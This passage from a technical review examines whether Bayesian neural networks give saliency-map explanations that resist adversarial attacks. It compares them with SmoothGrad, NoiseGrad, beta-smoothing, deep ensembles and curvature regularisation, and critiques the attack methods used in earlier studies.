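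### Bayesian networks trained against attacks

Another approach is to combine Bayesian inference with adversarial training. Adv-BNN, described by Feng and colleagues, does this, for example, by training a BNN on attacked images. A later comment by Zimmermann found that Adv-BNN was significantly less robust when the attacker used expected (averaged) gradients. These gradients made the attack stronger in that case, even though they are weaker than the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss.

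Feng and colleagues object that replacing the training images with attacked ones changes the posterior the method approximates, so any robustness may come from the adversarial training alone. They also cite Doan and colleagues, who found that training a BNN this way can make the posterior collapse onto one solution. Such a collapse would defeat the purpose of averaging explanations. Doan and colleagues proposed a different training objective to prevent it.

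### What carries over to explanations

A network with vulnerable predictions can still have stable explanations. A linear classifier is easy to fool, for example, but its input gradient is the same everywhere. The findings of Feng and colleagues therefore remove a reason to expect saliency maps from Bayesian networks to be stable, but they do not show that the maps are unstable.

The problems Feng and colleagues found in the code for the 2020 experiments do cast doubt on the measurements in the explanation paper, where Carbone and colleagues define their FGSM attack with the same averaged gradient as in 2020. But Feng and colleagues did not examine BayesianRelevance, the separate code for the explanation experiments. It may also apply softmax twice or produce zero gradients, but this is only an inference from the shared authors and formula.

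If the gradients were zero for some images, the BNN could appear much more stable than it is. Suppose that the top-pixel overlap is 0.4 for both the deterministic network and the BNN whenever an attack perturbs the image, but that zero gradients cause the attack on the BNN to leave half the images unchanged. The unchanged images have an overlap of 1, so the BNN's average rises to 0.7 without any real improvement. Their softmax robustness is also 1, which would help produce the positive correlation that Carbone and colleagues observed between stable predictions and stable maps.

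Two of their results suggest that zero gradients are not the whole explanation. First, the Bayesian map in their MNIST example changed, so the attack must have perturbed that image, unless the two maps used different posterior samples. Second, the overlaps rose with the number of posterior samples. If each sampled network independently had a zero gradient half the time, the average gradient over 10 networks would be zero in only 0.1 per cent of cases, so more samples would make the attack stronger. The second argument fails if the same easy images produce zero gradients in every network.

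The saved images would settle the question for FGSM. With a budget of 0.2, FGSM should change a pixel by exactly 0.2 if it starts between 0.2 and 0.8. Any pixel in this range that stays the same must have had a zero gradient.

Direct attacks on the explanation need a separate check because their main objective is a function of the saliency map, not the training loss. For the top-k attack, averaging the saliency maps and then computing the objective gives the same result as averaging the objective values, as long as the attacker takes the top pixels from the averaged map. This is because the objective is a sum of relevance scores.

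The order does matter for the attack that steers a map towards a target $R^t$, because its loss is quadratic. With $R_n$ for the map of sampled network $n$ and $\bar R$ for the average map,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \lVert R_n-R^t\rVert^2 \;=\; \lVert \bar R-R^t\rVert^2+\frac{1}{N}\sum_n\lVert R_n-\bar R\rVert^2.$$

An attacker who averages the individual losses also tries to reduce the disagreement between the networks' maps, which doesn't bring the average map closer to the target. If two networks give a pixel relevances of 0 and 2 and the target is 1, the average map already matches the target, but the averaged loss is still 1.

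These attacks can suffer from gradient masking too. Carbone and colleagues mention replacing the activations with softplus only for the target-map attack. Without softplus, a top-k attack on an Epsilon-rule map would mostly dim important pixels and have little information about how to change the gradient itself.

Step size is another concern. Feng and colleagues found that a paper on regularised BNNs by Zhang and colleagues used a PGD step size of 10,000 for pixels between 0 and 1, and attacked a single randomly sampled network. They reduced the step to a tenth of the budget and attacked the average prediction without the double softmax. At a budget of 0.3, accuracy fell from 3.64 to 0.04 per cent under PGD and from 25.30 to 8.63 per cent under FGSM. Only the PGD figure depends on the step size. The direct explanation attacks used a step of 0.5, which may raise the same concern.

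### A decisive test

A convincing test would attack the explanation that a user of the BNN actually sees. It could adapt the checklist that Feng and colleagues give for attacks on predictions:

1. Fix one set of 100 posterior samples and use it for the maps before and after the attack.
2. Replace the activations with softplus during the search, differentiate the averaged map, and compute the final maps on the original networks.
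3. Take several hundred steps, each at most a tenth of the budget, from several random starting points. Record how often the gradient is zero and how far the pixels move.
4. Limit the change in the averaged raw score as well as requiring the same predicted class, so that a change in the map can't simply reflect a change in the output.
5. Repeat the attack at several budgets, including some at which the deterministic network's map changes only partly.
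6. Compare the result with random noise and with perturbations made against individual sampled networks and the deterministic network. If any of these changes the averaged map more than the direct attack does, the direct attack is too weak.

Using all 100 networks at each of 300 steps for 500 images takes 15 million computations of a map and its derivative for each LRP rule, before any restarts. Drawing 10 of the networks at each step, as Feng and colleagues did for predictions, would reduce that to 1.5 million, which should be feasible for MNIST networks.

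The test should compare a deterministic network, an ensemble of deterministic networks and a BNN, all with the same architecture and similar accuracy, and each trained several times. If the overlap of the Bayesian maps keeps falling towards the deterministic level as the number of attack steps increases, weak attacks explain the published advantage. If the overlap levels off well above the deterministic level, only a consistent advantage over the ensemble would support the claim that the improvement is specifically Bayesian.

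## What disagreement among posterior samples says about an explanation

Averaging 100 saliency maps discards information about how much they differ. In *How Much Can I Trust You?*, Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020) kept that information by treating each pixel's relevance as a random variable. They drew weights from the posterior, computed one map for each draw, and reported percentiles of the relevance at each pixel. They call this Bayesian LRP when the underlying method is LRP, but the procedure works with any explanation method.

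### One pixel in five networks

Suppose five sampled networks give the same pixel relevances of 3, 2, −1, 4 and 2.

| Summary | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean | 2 |
| Median | 2 |
| Standard deviation | 1.67 |
| Coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) | 0.84 |
| 5th percentile, or intersection | −1 |
| 95th percentile, or union | 4 |
| Share of samples with clearly positive relevance | 0.8 |

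The names "intersection" and "union" come from *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bykov, Höhne and colleagues, 2021). A pixel is positive in the intersection if it is evidence for the class in at least about 95 per cent of the sampled networks, and positive in the union if it is in at least about 5 per cent. The pixel above is positive in the union but not in the intersection, because it is evidence against the class in one network in five.

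With five samples, these percentiles are the smallest and largest values. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) gives the probability that a new sample falls between the $k$-th and $\ell$-th smallest of $S$ samples as $(\ell-k)/(S+1)$. That is 67 per cent for the smallest and largest of five, and 89 per cent for the 5th and 95th of 100. This applies to another map of the same image from the same approximate posterior, not to the map of an attacked image. It also requires the samples to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally probable, and successive HMC samples aren't.

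A percentile map need not be the explanation of any network. Suppose two networks both have a score of 6 and give two pixels the relevances (5, 1) and (1, 5). The mean map (3, 3) adds up to 6, but the pixel-by-pixel minimum (1, 1) adds up to 2 and the maximum (5, 5) to 10. By contrast with percentile maps, the mean map is the map of the average score for the input gradient, and Bykov and colleagues prove the same for Integrated Gradients and for the Epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 0$ in ReLU networks.

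### What percentile maps reveal

In the 2020 experiments, standard LRP gave positive relevance to both a castle and a lamppost when explaining a photograph of the castle. The 5th-percentile map, taken over Monte Carlo dropout samples, kept the castle's relevance positive but made the lamppost's negative.

Bykov and colleagues also replaced the most relevant pixels with random values and measured how quickly the score for the true class fell. On 1,000 MNIST and 300 ImageNet images, the 5th-percentile map identified the most important pixels more accurately than standard LRP. The median map performed much like standard LRP.

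Their 2021 paper measured how well the maps located an MNIST digit placed on a randomly chosen photograph. The table gives the results for an ensemble of 100 networks and 10,000 images. AUC is the probability that a random digit pixel has higher relevance than a random background pixel.

| Map | Share of positive relevance on the digit | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 25% | 0.50 |
| 5th percentile | 99.99% | 0.16 |
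| Mean | 94% | 0.50 |
| 95th percentile | 77% | 0.88 |

Bykov and colleagues conclude that the union shows more of what the network has learned about the object. But the AUCs of the two percentile maps are almost symmetric around 0.5, probably because relevance varies more between networks on the digit than on the background. That variation raises the digit's 95th percentile and lowers its 5th. The union's high AUC may therefore reflect disagreement between networks as much as relevance.

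The intersection can also be empty. When the samples came from a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around one trained network, the intersection's average share on the digit was only 78 per cent, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points across images. A share of 100 per cent for most images and zero for about a fifth of them would give roughly these figures.

Samples can agree on evidence that isn't sensible. In one dataset, classifiers learn to recognise horses by a watermark, like the copyright tag in the opening section. The watermark remained highly relevant in the 5th-percentile map because all the sampled networks had learned from the same misleading photographs.

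### Agreement and stability

Agreement among the samples on one image, stability of their mean when the image changes, and stability of their spread are separate properties. The table shows one pixel's relevance in four sampled networks before and after four hypothetical attacks.

| Original image | Attacked image | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | −2, −2, −2, −2 | 2 → −2 | 0 → 0 |
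| 10, −6, 10, −6 | −6, 10, −6, 10 | 2 → 2 | 8 → 8 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 10, −6, 10, −6 | 2 → 2 | 0 → 8 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 6, −10, 6, −10 | 2 → −2 | 0 → 8 |

In the top row, the networks agree perfectly both times, yet the explanation reverses. In the second row, the mean stays at 2, although every network's relevance changes by 16 and no network ever gives the pixel a relevance of 2. A user who sees only the mean could not tell whether the networks agree.

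The cancellation theorem relies on such disagreement, since spurious gradients can cancel only if they differ between samples. A wide spread is therefore normal for a posterior that satisfies the theorem, even for an image that nobody has attacked. Drawing more samples makes the mean more precise but doesn't narrow the spread.

Explanations from different posterior samples can fall into groups, which a standard deviation doesn't show. For one Fashion MNIST image of trousers, Bykov and colleagues grouped the gradient maps of a dropout network into seven clusters. They suggest showing users the average map of each cluster and its share of the samples, so that they can see the main alternatives. However, the number of clusters depends on the clustering algorithm and doesn't by itself prove that the network has seven distinct strategies.

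In *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025) added Gaussian noise to either the last layer's weights or the input, and measured the variance of the resulting maps, normalised by the size of the original map. With noisy weights, this variance grew in proportion to the noise variance for all five explanation methods. This is unsurprising for gradient maps, because the gradient of a raw score is linear in the last layer's weights.

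As the noise added to MNIST images shrank, the variance of the four gradient-based methods levelled off instead of falling towards zero, even at a standard deviation of one millionth. Removing the ReLU eliminated this plateau. The images presumably lie almost exactly on kinks in the network's function, perhaps because of their uniform black backgrounds. The results are averages over only ten images, but they show that maps can be insensitive to small changes in the weights and still very sensitive to changes in the input.

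Agreement on the prediction doesn't guarantee agreement on the explanation either. The networks with maps (5, 1) and (1, 5) have identical scores, but the relevance of each pixel has a variance of 4. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) describes a method that uses such pixel variances to explain the uncertainty of the prediction. The method is valid only under specific constraints, including that the relevances are linear in the prediction and add up to it. Even then, the variance of the score also depends on the covariances between pixels. In this example, the covariance of −4 counts twice and cancels the two variances, so the prediction has no uncertainty.

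Marjanović and colleagues studied the plausibility of language models' saliency maps, meaning their agreement with the words that human annotators had marked. They found that maps for highly uncertain predictions were not necessarily less plausible. For models trained on noisy text, the correlation between uncertainty and plausibility could even be moderately positive.

### Does a small spread indicate a good explanation?

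Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks*, computed the mean, standard deviation and coefficient of variation of sampled maps. Their samples came from four sources:

- ensembles of separately trained networks;
- Monte Carlo dropout;
- DropConnect, which switches off weights instead of neurons;
- Flipout, a form of variational inference.

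They tested guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10 and on FER+, a dataset of facial expressions. On California Housing, a table of house prices, they replaced Integrated Gradients with LIME. They concluded from example maps that guided backpropagation gives explanations with low uncertainty, and that combining it with any of the four sources of samples can produce useful, confident explanations.

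The low uncertainty only weakly supports that recommendation. Guided backpropagation's maps barely changed in the earlier test with random weights, so networks with different weights may produce similar maps whether or not those maps are right.

Pixels whose relevance has a large standard deviation can still be important. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro deleted pixels from CIFAR-10 images in order of their mean relevance, and then in order of its standard deviation. For guided backpropagation with ensembles, deleting by standard deviation lowered the class score slightly faster for nine of the ten classes, so the pixels on which the networks disagreed most were evidently among the most important. Similarly, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024) report in *VOICE*, using a measure of uncertainty based on contrastive explanations, that when a prediction is wrong, uncertainty is often high for the same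 features that the explanation highlights.

Dividing by the mean corrects for this, but the coefficient of variation becomes very large when positive and negative relevances nearly cancel. A pixel with relevances of 10 and −9.9 in two networks has a coefficient of about 200.

Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye (2024), in *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty*, propose two minimum requirements for this spread. It should grow as one replaces the network's weights with random values, layer by layer, and be larger for a network trained on random labels than for one trained on true labels. Their results are below, with a dash for combinations they did not test.

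| Dataset | Samples from | Check | Guided backpropagation | Integrated Gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | Random weights | Pass | Pass | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | Random labels | Pass | Pass | – |
| Housing | Dropout | Random weights | Pass | – | Fail |
| Housing | Dropout | Random labels | Fail | – | Pass |
| Housing | DropConnect | Random weights | Fail | – | Fail |
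| Housing | DropConnect | Random labels | Fail | – | Fail |
| Housing | Flipout | Random weights | Fail | – | Fail |
| Housing | Flipout | Random labels | Fail | – | Pass |
| Housing | Ensembles | Random weights | Pass | – | Pass |
| Housing | Ensembles | Random labels | Pass | – | Pass |

Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye conclude that dropout and ensembles always pass with all three explanation methods. Their results don't support this, because dropout fails two of its four checks on the housing data and they never combined ensembles with Integrated Gradients.

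The CIFAR-10 passes are also questionable. The test there used structural similarity to measure whether the spread map changed, not whether the spread grew. With random labels, the similarity for Integrated Gradients was still 0.894 out of 1, so the spread map had hardly changed. With random weights, an example image's spread map became almost blank. This suggests that the spread shrank, which would be a failure by the stated criterion.

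Ensembles may succeed simply because each network receives its own random weights, which makes the networks disagree more. On the housing data, the other methods sampled only the last layer, so all their samples shared the same random weights in the earlier layers. In any case, neither check alters the input, so a method can pass both and still fail to detect a manipulated image.

### Would a manipulated explanation look uncertain?

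A wide spread among the sampled networks' saliency maps can reveal an attack only if the attack affects the networks differently. If the perturbation moves all the maps in the same direction, as in the top row of the earlier table, the samples agree on the manipulated explanation.

In *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, Rieger and Hansen (2020) attacked the guided backpropagation maps of VGG-16 for 100 images and then computed LRP maps for the same perturbed images. The LRP maps moved much less towards the attacker's target. A sudden disagreement between methods might therefore reveal an attack aimed at one of them. Posterior samples may not offer the same protection, because they share an architecture, training data and an explanation method, so perturbations may transfer between them more easily.

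Someone checking an image usually has no unperturbed copy to compare it with, so they would have to judge the disagreement among posterior samples against that for other images. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) offers thresholds for a reliability score based on agreement among models with equivalent predictions. It recommends reporting an explanation when the score is above 0.7 and flagging uncertainty when it is below 0.5, but describes the score as a heuristic without formal guarantees. An attacker only has to keep the disagreement within the normal range to get past such a threshold.

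The percentile maps differ in how easily an attacker could change them. With 100 samples, an attacker can remove a pixel from the intersection by making its relevance negative in five networks, but adding a false pixel requires positive relevance in at least 96. The union is easier to add to than to remove from, since positive relevance in six networks is enough to add a pixel. The intersection is therefore better protected against false pixels than against missing ones, provided the networks don't all respond to the perturbation in the same way.

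An attacker could also minimise the disagreement directly. For a target map $R^t$, the objective would be

$$\lVert \bar R(\tilde{x})-R^t\rVert^2+\mu\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_n\lVert R_n(\tilde{x})-\bar R(\tilde{x})\rVert^2,$$

plus the usual term for preserving the output. With $\mu = 1$, this is the averaged loss from the previous section, which suits an attacker who wants the samples to agree as well as the mean map to move. The extra term may force the attacker to accept a poorer match to the target or use a larger perturbation.

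Similar attacks already work on the uncertainty of predictions. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) used a perturbation to attack a network trained with variational inference, and almost eliminated the difference between its uncertainty on MNIST digits and on unfamiliar images. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) tested uncertainty for detecting adversarial images and warns that attackers could evade detection by also constraining the uncertainty.

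No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether the spread of posterior saliency maps reveals an explanation attack, or whether an attacker can suppress it. Chiaburu and colleagues come closest, but they used only Gaussian noise and left adversarial noise for future work. An attack on the mean map already computes the individual maps, so recording their spread would add almost no computation. Researchers running this test would need to report how often the spread flags unperturbed images as well as attacked ones, and to repeat the attack with $\mu$ above zero.

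## Averaging over noisy inputs or weights without a full posterior

A posterior average might make explanations more stable simply because it is an average. Several methods that need less computation also average or otherwise smooth saliency maps, and most require only one ordinary trained network. If they stabilise maps as well as a BNN does, the posterior adds little for this purpose.

### Noisy inputs and smoother activations

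SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise to the image $N$ times and averages the resulting maps:

$$\bar R(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(x+\xi_i),\qquad \xi_i\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

*SmoothGrad* (2017) conjectures that gradient maps look noisy because the gradients themselves are noisy, so it averages the maps from several noisy copies of the input. Users typically average 10 to 50 copies and set the standard deviation of the added noise, $\sigma$, to 10 or 20 per cent of the range of pixel values.

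Dombrowski and colleagues proposed beta-smoothing, which replaces every ReLU with a softplus and computes the saliency map on the altered network, while the original network still makes the prediction. The defence uses a $\beta$ of about 1, far below the value an attacker uses, because the bound on curvature is proportional to $\beta$.

For a single neuron, the two methods are nearly the same. The gradient of $\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)$ is $w$ when the neuron is on and zero when it is off, so averaging over noise gives $w$ times the probability that the neuron is on. If the noise along $w$ follows a logistic distribution of sharpness $\beta$, this average is

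$$\frac{w}{1+e^{-\beta\,w\cdot x/\lVert w\rVert}},$$

which is exactly the gradient of a softplus of sharpness $\beta/\lVert w\rVert$. Logistic noise closely resembles Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about $1.74/\beta$.

In this formula, a softplus with $\beta = 1$ corresponds to noise of about 0.17 for a neuron with weight norm 10, but 1.74 for one with weight norm 1, so beta-smoothing smooths neurons with small weights over much longer distances. The theorem covers only one layer, but Dombrowski and colleagues found that the two methods also gave visually similar maps for deeper networks.

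In the two-input example network, $S = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+3x_2)$, changing each feature by 0.01 reversed the input-gradient map. Smoothing almost eliminates the jump:

| Method | Map at (1.01, 1) | Map at (1, 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1 | 2.06, 1.94 | 1.94, 2.06 |
| Beta-smoothing, β = 1 | 1.99, 1.94 | 1.98, 1.95 |

The SmoothGrad values are for infinitely many noisy copies of the input. With 50 copies, each score has a standard error of 0.14, larger than the 0.11 change caused by the attack. Beta-smoothing has no sampling error.

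Smoothing also limits how fast a map can change in a ReLU network, where the curvature bound is infinite. If the input gradient is never longer than $L$, moving the input a distance $d$ changes the exact SmoothGrad map by at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,L\,d/\sigma$, because the noise distributions around the two inputs mostly overlap when $d$ is small. This bound is too loose to be useful for a large photograph. Under the trailer-truck budget, $d$ can be about $60\sigma$ even at 20 per cent noise, which makes the bound nearly $50L$, although any two gradients can differ by at most $2L$.

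### Direct attacks on smoothed maps

In the first of two tests of smoothing, Dombrowski and colleagues took images they had manipulated to fool an unsmoothed map. Lowering $\beta$ recovered the original explanation for all the methods they considered, and raising SmoothGrad's noise level had the same effect. But this attacker didn't know about the smoothing.

They then attacked the smoothed maps directly, with 100 targeted attacks each on the unsmoothed, SmoothGrad and beta-smoothed versions of the input gradient and LRP. The smoothed maps were much less similar to the attacker's target, although the perturbations were about as large as before or slightly larger. SmoothGrad and beta-smoothing were about equally robust, but beta-smoothing needed only one forward and backward pass, while SmoothGrad needed one for each noisy copy.

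Most attacks on unsmoothed maps ran for 1,500 steps, but for five of the six explanation methods, the attack on the beta-smoothed map ran for 500 or fewer. A smoother objective may need fewer steps, but the shorter search could also make the defence look stronger than it is. This concern doesn't apply to SmoothGrad, whose attacks ran for 1,500 steps with a higher learning rate than the attacks on unsmoothed maps. More generally, a map's distance from the attack's chosen target doesn't measure how far the map moved from its original.

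Repetto and colleagues also found SmoothGrad the most robust method overall for convolutional networks, although the top-k attack they used may have lacked useful gradients on ReLU networks. Direct attacks on smoothed maps therefore provide reasonable evidence that smoothing can make a single deterministic network's explanations considerably more stable without Bayesian inference.

### Noise in the weights

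*NoiseGrad* (Bykov, Hedström and colleagues, 2021) perturbs the network instead of the image. It multiplies each trained weight by a random number with mean 1 and averages the resulting saliency maps. FusionGrad adds noise to the input as well. Bykov and colleagues say that ten samples of each kind of noise are enough, but FusionGrad's formula pairs every noisy input with every noisy network, so it requires 100 maps.

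The weight noise should be large enough to reduce the network's accuracy above chance by about 5 per cent. For a ten-class network with 90 per cent accuracy, that means a drop to 86 per cent. The noise is a deliberately crude substitute for a posterior and needs no retraining.

The experiment used a small residual network and 256 images of MNIST digits on photographic backgrounds. Localisation is the share of the most relevant pixels that fall inside a box around the digit. Faithfulness is the correlation between the relevance of randomly chosen pixels and the drop in the score when those pixels are set to black. The estimate of max-sensitivity uses ten random perturbations of up to 0.2 per pixel, and a lower value is better.

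| Method | Localisation | Faithfulness | Max-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.076 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.059 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.022 |
| FusionGrad | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.015 |

NoiseGrad reduced max-sensitivity by 71 per cent, and SmoothGrad reduced it by 23 per cent. But the measurement used ten random perturbations, which are a much weaker test than an attack. Max-sensitivity also falls if averaging makes the whole map fainter, unless one rescales the maps first.

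Bykov and colleagues also compared NoiseGrad with two versions of the Laplace approximation on a larger network. The maps looked only slightly different and located objects about equally well. This suggests that the exact shape of the weight distribution matters little for the averaged map, at least near one trained network. A Laplace approximation covers only one solution, so the comparison doesn't show that NoiseGrad can replace a posterior that covers several distinct ones.

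Monte Carlo dropout also varies a single trained network. In the digit-localisation experiment of *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, Bykov and colleagues found that maps averaged over dropout samples had 91 per cent of their positive relevance on the digit, compared with 92 per cent for the standard map. They did not test the maps under adversarial perturbation.

### Averaging over training runs

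The networks in a deep ensemble differ only in the random choices made in training. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured how much these choices affect an explanation. They trained 30 networks of each type and divided the length of the mean saliency map by the total standard deviation across networks. A ratio below 1 means the variation from these random choices is larger than the signal the networks share.

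| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | Imagenette, ResNet18 | Imagenette, ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.59 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Adding SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients made little difference on ResNet18 and lowered the ratio on ResNet101, although the SmoothGrad figures come from only 50 images. Smoothing one network's map evidently does not remove the quirks of its training run, and using softplus throughout VGG19 did not remove them either.

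Averaging over 30 networks raises the ratio by a factor of about 5.5, and averaging over 50 raises it by a factor of about 7. But this requires training every one of those networks, and Woerl and colleagues did not test whether the average resists an attack. They also had a different goal, which was to find the features of the data that matter for a class, regardless of how any particular network behaves.

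### Do these methods vary the right things?

Carbone and colleagues (2020) argue that simpler kinds of randomness can't replace a posterior. Bootstrapping, which trains each network on a random resample of the data, varies the networks along the data manifold but not off it. They also expect gradient smoothing to fail, because only Bayesian averaging takes the manifold's geometry into account. Both arguments concern attacks on predictions, and they concede that the posterior is probably not the only ensemble whose gradients cancel.

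For the two-pixel images, whether the bootstrap argument holds depends on the networks' initial weights. Training never changes the corner pixel's weight $w_2$, whichever images the resample contains. If every network starts with $w_2 = 10$, the averaged map still gives the corner pixel a relevance of 10. If each network draws its own initial $w_2$ from a distribution with mean zero, the average tends towards zero. The random initial weights cause this cancellation, with or without bootstrapping.

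This extends to deep networks if the data lie on a linear subspace. Under plain gradient descent, each update to a first-layer neuron's weights is a combination of training images, so it lies in the subspace. The part of the weight vector perpendicular to the subspace therefore keeps its initial value, or shrinks under weight decay. Its sign is random and doesn't affect the rest of training, so the gradient component perpendicular to the subspace averages to zero over initialisations. An ordinary deep ensemble thus has the same cancellation as the posterior.

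Initial weights may matter more than resampling the training data. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) used gradient saliency to select features from molecular data on corals. With the same training samples and different random seeds, the selections overlapped no more than random ones, with a stability index of 0.00 to 0.06. With the same initial weights and different training samples, the index was 0.13 to 0.30. The evidence is weak because there were only thirteen samples.

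In larger networks, variation comes from randomness during training, such as the order of the images, as well as from the initial weights. When Woerl and colleagues gave all their ResNet18 networks the same initial weights, the signal-to-noise ratio rose only from 0.69 to 0.83.

For $x_1+10(x_2-½)$, SmoothGrad, NoiseGrad and Monte Carlo dropout all keep an average relevance of 10 for the corner pixel $x_2$, because they sample only around one trained network. Smoothing therefore fails to cancel the misleading relevance, as the objection to it holds, but contrary to that objection the map is stable, because the gradient is the same everywhere.

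Where the gradient does vary across inputs, SmoothGrad can average out the variation. For the oscillating score $x_1 + 10\sin(1000\,x_1)(x_2-½)$, it gives the correct map, $(1, 0)$, with $\sigma = 0.1$ and a great many noisy copies. It needs that many because the gradient with respect to $x_1$ is enormous away from the line $x_2 = ½$. The noise also covers directions off the manifold, since nearly all of it points that way.

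Carbone's ensemble of 100 deterministic networks was as vulnerable to FGSM and PGD as a single network, even though its normal gradients should have cancelled, at least for pixels that are black in every image. Something other than this cancellation must therefore explain why the BNN resisted the same attacks, and one possibility is that the attack was faulty.

### Combining explanation methods

Rieger and Hansen's defence combines the maps of several explanation methods for the same network and image. It relies on the condition that an attack against one method affects the others less, as it did in their test with guided backpropagation and LRP. If an attack changes one of four equally scaled maps and the other three stay the same, the average of all four changes by a quarter as much.

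An attacker who knows how the methods are combined can target the average directly. This is harder if the methods respond to different perturbations, but Dombrowski and colleagues manipulated each of six methods separately, so none of them can be relied on to stabilize the average.

The combined map can also be hard to interpret. For the example network at $(2, 1)$, gradient times input gives $(6, 1)$ and the Alpha-Beta rule gives $(4, 3)$. Their average, $(5, 2)$, still adds up to the score of 7, but averaging either map with the input gradient, $(3, 1)$, would mix contributions to the score with rates of change.

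### Cost and missing comparisons

None of these studies compares a BNN, a deep ensemble and SmoothGrad under the same explanation attack, let alone with equal compute. Dombrowski and colleagues come closest for input smoothing, and Bykov and colleagues come closest for weight noise. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro compared ensembles with three approximate Bayesian methods but did not attack the saliency maps.

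| Method | What varies | Extra training | Maps per explanation | Stability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-smoothing | Nothing; softplus replaces ReLU | None | 1 | Direct attack |
| SmoothGrad | Input | None | 10–50 | Direct attack |
| NoiseGrad | Weights near one solution | None | About 10 | Random noise |
| FusionGrad | Input and weights | None | About 100 | Random noise |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Active neurons | None if the network already uses dropout | One per sample | None in these studies |
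| Deep ensemble | Whole training run | One run per network | 30–50 | None in these studies |
| BNN | Posterior sample | HMC or VI | Up to 100 | Direct attack, ten steps |

A fair comparison could allow 100 maps per explanation, from 100 posterior samples, 100 noisy copies for one deterministic network, or ten noisy copies for each network in an ensemble of ten. It should also include beta-smoothing, which needs only one map.

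### Does smoothing make explanations less faithful?

Smoothing can make a saliency map less accurate for small input changes but more accurate for large ones. At $(1.01, 1)$ in the example network, the input gradient $(3, 1)$ correctly predicts the effect of changing either feature by 0.001, but the SmoothGrad map $(2.06, 1.94)$ does not. For changes of 0.5 up or down in one feature, the mean squared error is 0.48 for the input gradient and 0.24 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad has the lower error here because it averages gradients from both sides of the kink.

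On real images, the faithfulness scores in the NoiseGrad experiment rose slightly with smoothing, from 0.34 to at most 0.37, so there is no sign of a large loss. But the test turns pixels black, a large change that favours smoothed maps for the same reason. The results were less favourable when Bykov and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random ones. NoiseGrad and FusionGrad maps changed slightly less than SmoothGrad maps, so they depended a little less on what the network had learned.

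Bykov and colleagues also note that SmoothGrad's usual noise level is large enough to push images across the decision boundary and significantly reduce accuracy. The average therefore includes saliency maps for images that the network classifies differently from the original. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) use SmoothGrad partly to make heatmaps more visually appealing, and they caution in the appendix that the noise it removes may reflect real features of the model.

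Beta-smoothing explains a softplus version of the network, not the one used for predictions, and their maps can differ greatly. For DenseNet-121, the softplus maps no longer resembled the original network's maps when $\beta$ was below 30, and the defence uses a $\beta$ of about 1. Dombrowski and colleagues also observed that gradient maps at small $\beta$ became more similar to those of LRP, guided backpropagation and Pattern Attribution. This similarity is only partly reassuring, because guided backpropagation did badly in the test with random weights.

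## Training one network whose explanations are harder to change

Smoothing changes the saliency map but not the trained network. A developer can instead train a single network whose gradients vary less from one input to the next. The map then still describes the network that makes the prediction, and each explanation needs only one map. A fair test of BNNs has to include deterministic networks trained this way.

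### Lowering curvature during training

The Hessian norm limits how much a gradient map can change, so Dombrowski and colleagues reduced this norm in networks trained on CIFAR-10 by using weight decay, softplus activations and a direct penalty.

Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every update, which lowers the bound on the Hessian. Decay strengths from 0.00005 to 0.005 made saliency maps more stable at about the same accuracy, while strengths above 0.01 reduced accuracy drastically. A Gaussian prior on the weights has the same effect as weight decay, because its log density falls with the squared weights. A BNN therefore has weight decay built in, and its deterministic counterpart should have it too.

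Dombrowski and colleagues trained networks with softplus from the start, so the same network produces both the prediction and the saliency map, unlike in beta-smoothing. Accuracy stayed about the same with a sharpness $\beta$ of 5 or 10 and fell slightly at lower values.

The direct penalty adds the squared Hessian norm to the usual loss $L_0$:

$$L = L_0 + \zeta\sum_{x}\lVert H(x)\rVert_F^2.$$

For a CIFAR-10 image the Hessian has over nine million entries, and computing it takes one backward pass per colour value. Random vectors give a cheaper estimate. If the entries of $v$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected value of $\lVert Hv\rVert^2$ is $\lVert H\rVert_F^2$. Take

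$$H=\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\3&4\end{pmatrix},$$

whose squared entries sum to 34. The vector $(1,1)$ gives $Hv=(3,7)$, with squared length 58, and $(1,-1)$ gives $(-3,-1)$, with squared length 10. Their average is 34. Each random vector needs only two backward passes. The penalty requires a smooth activation such as softplus.

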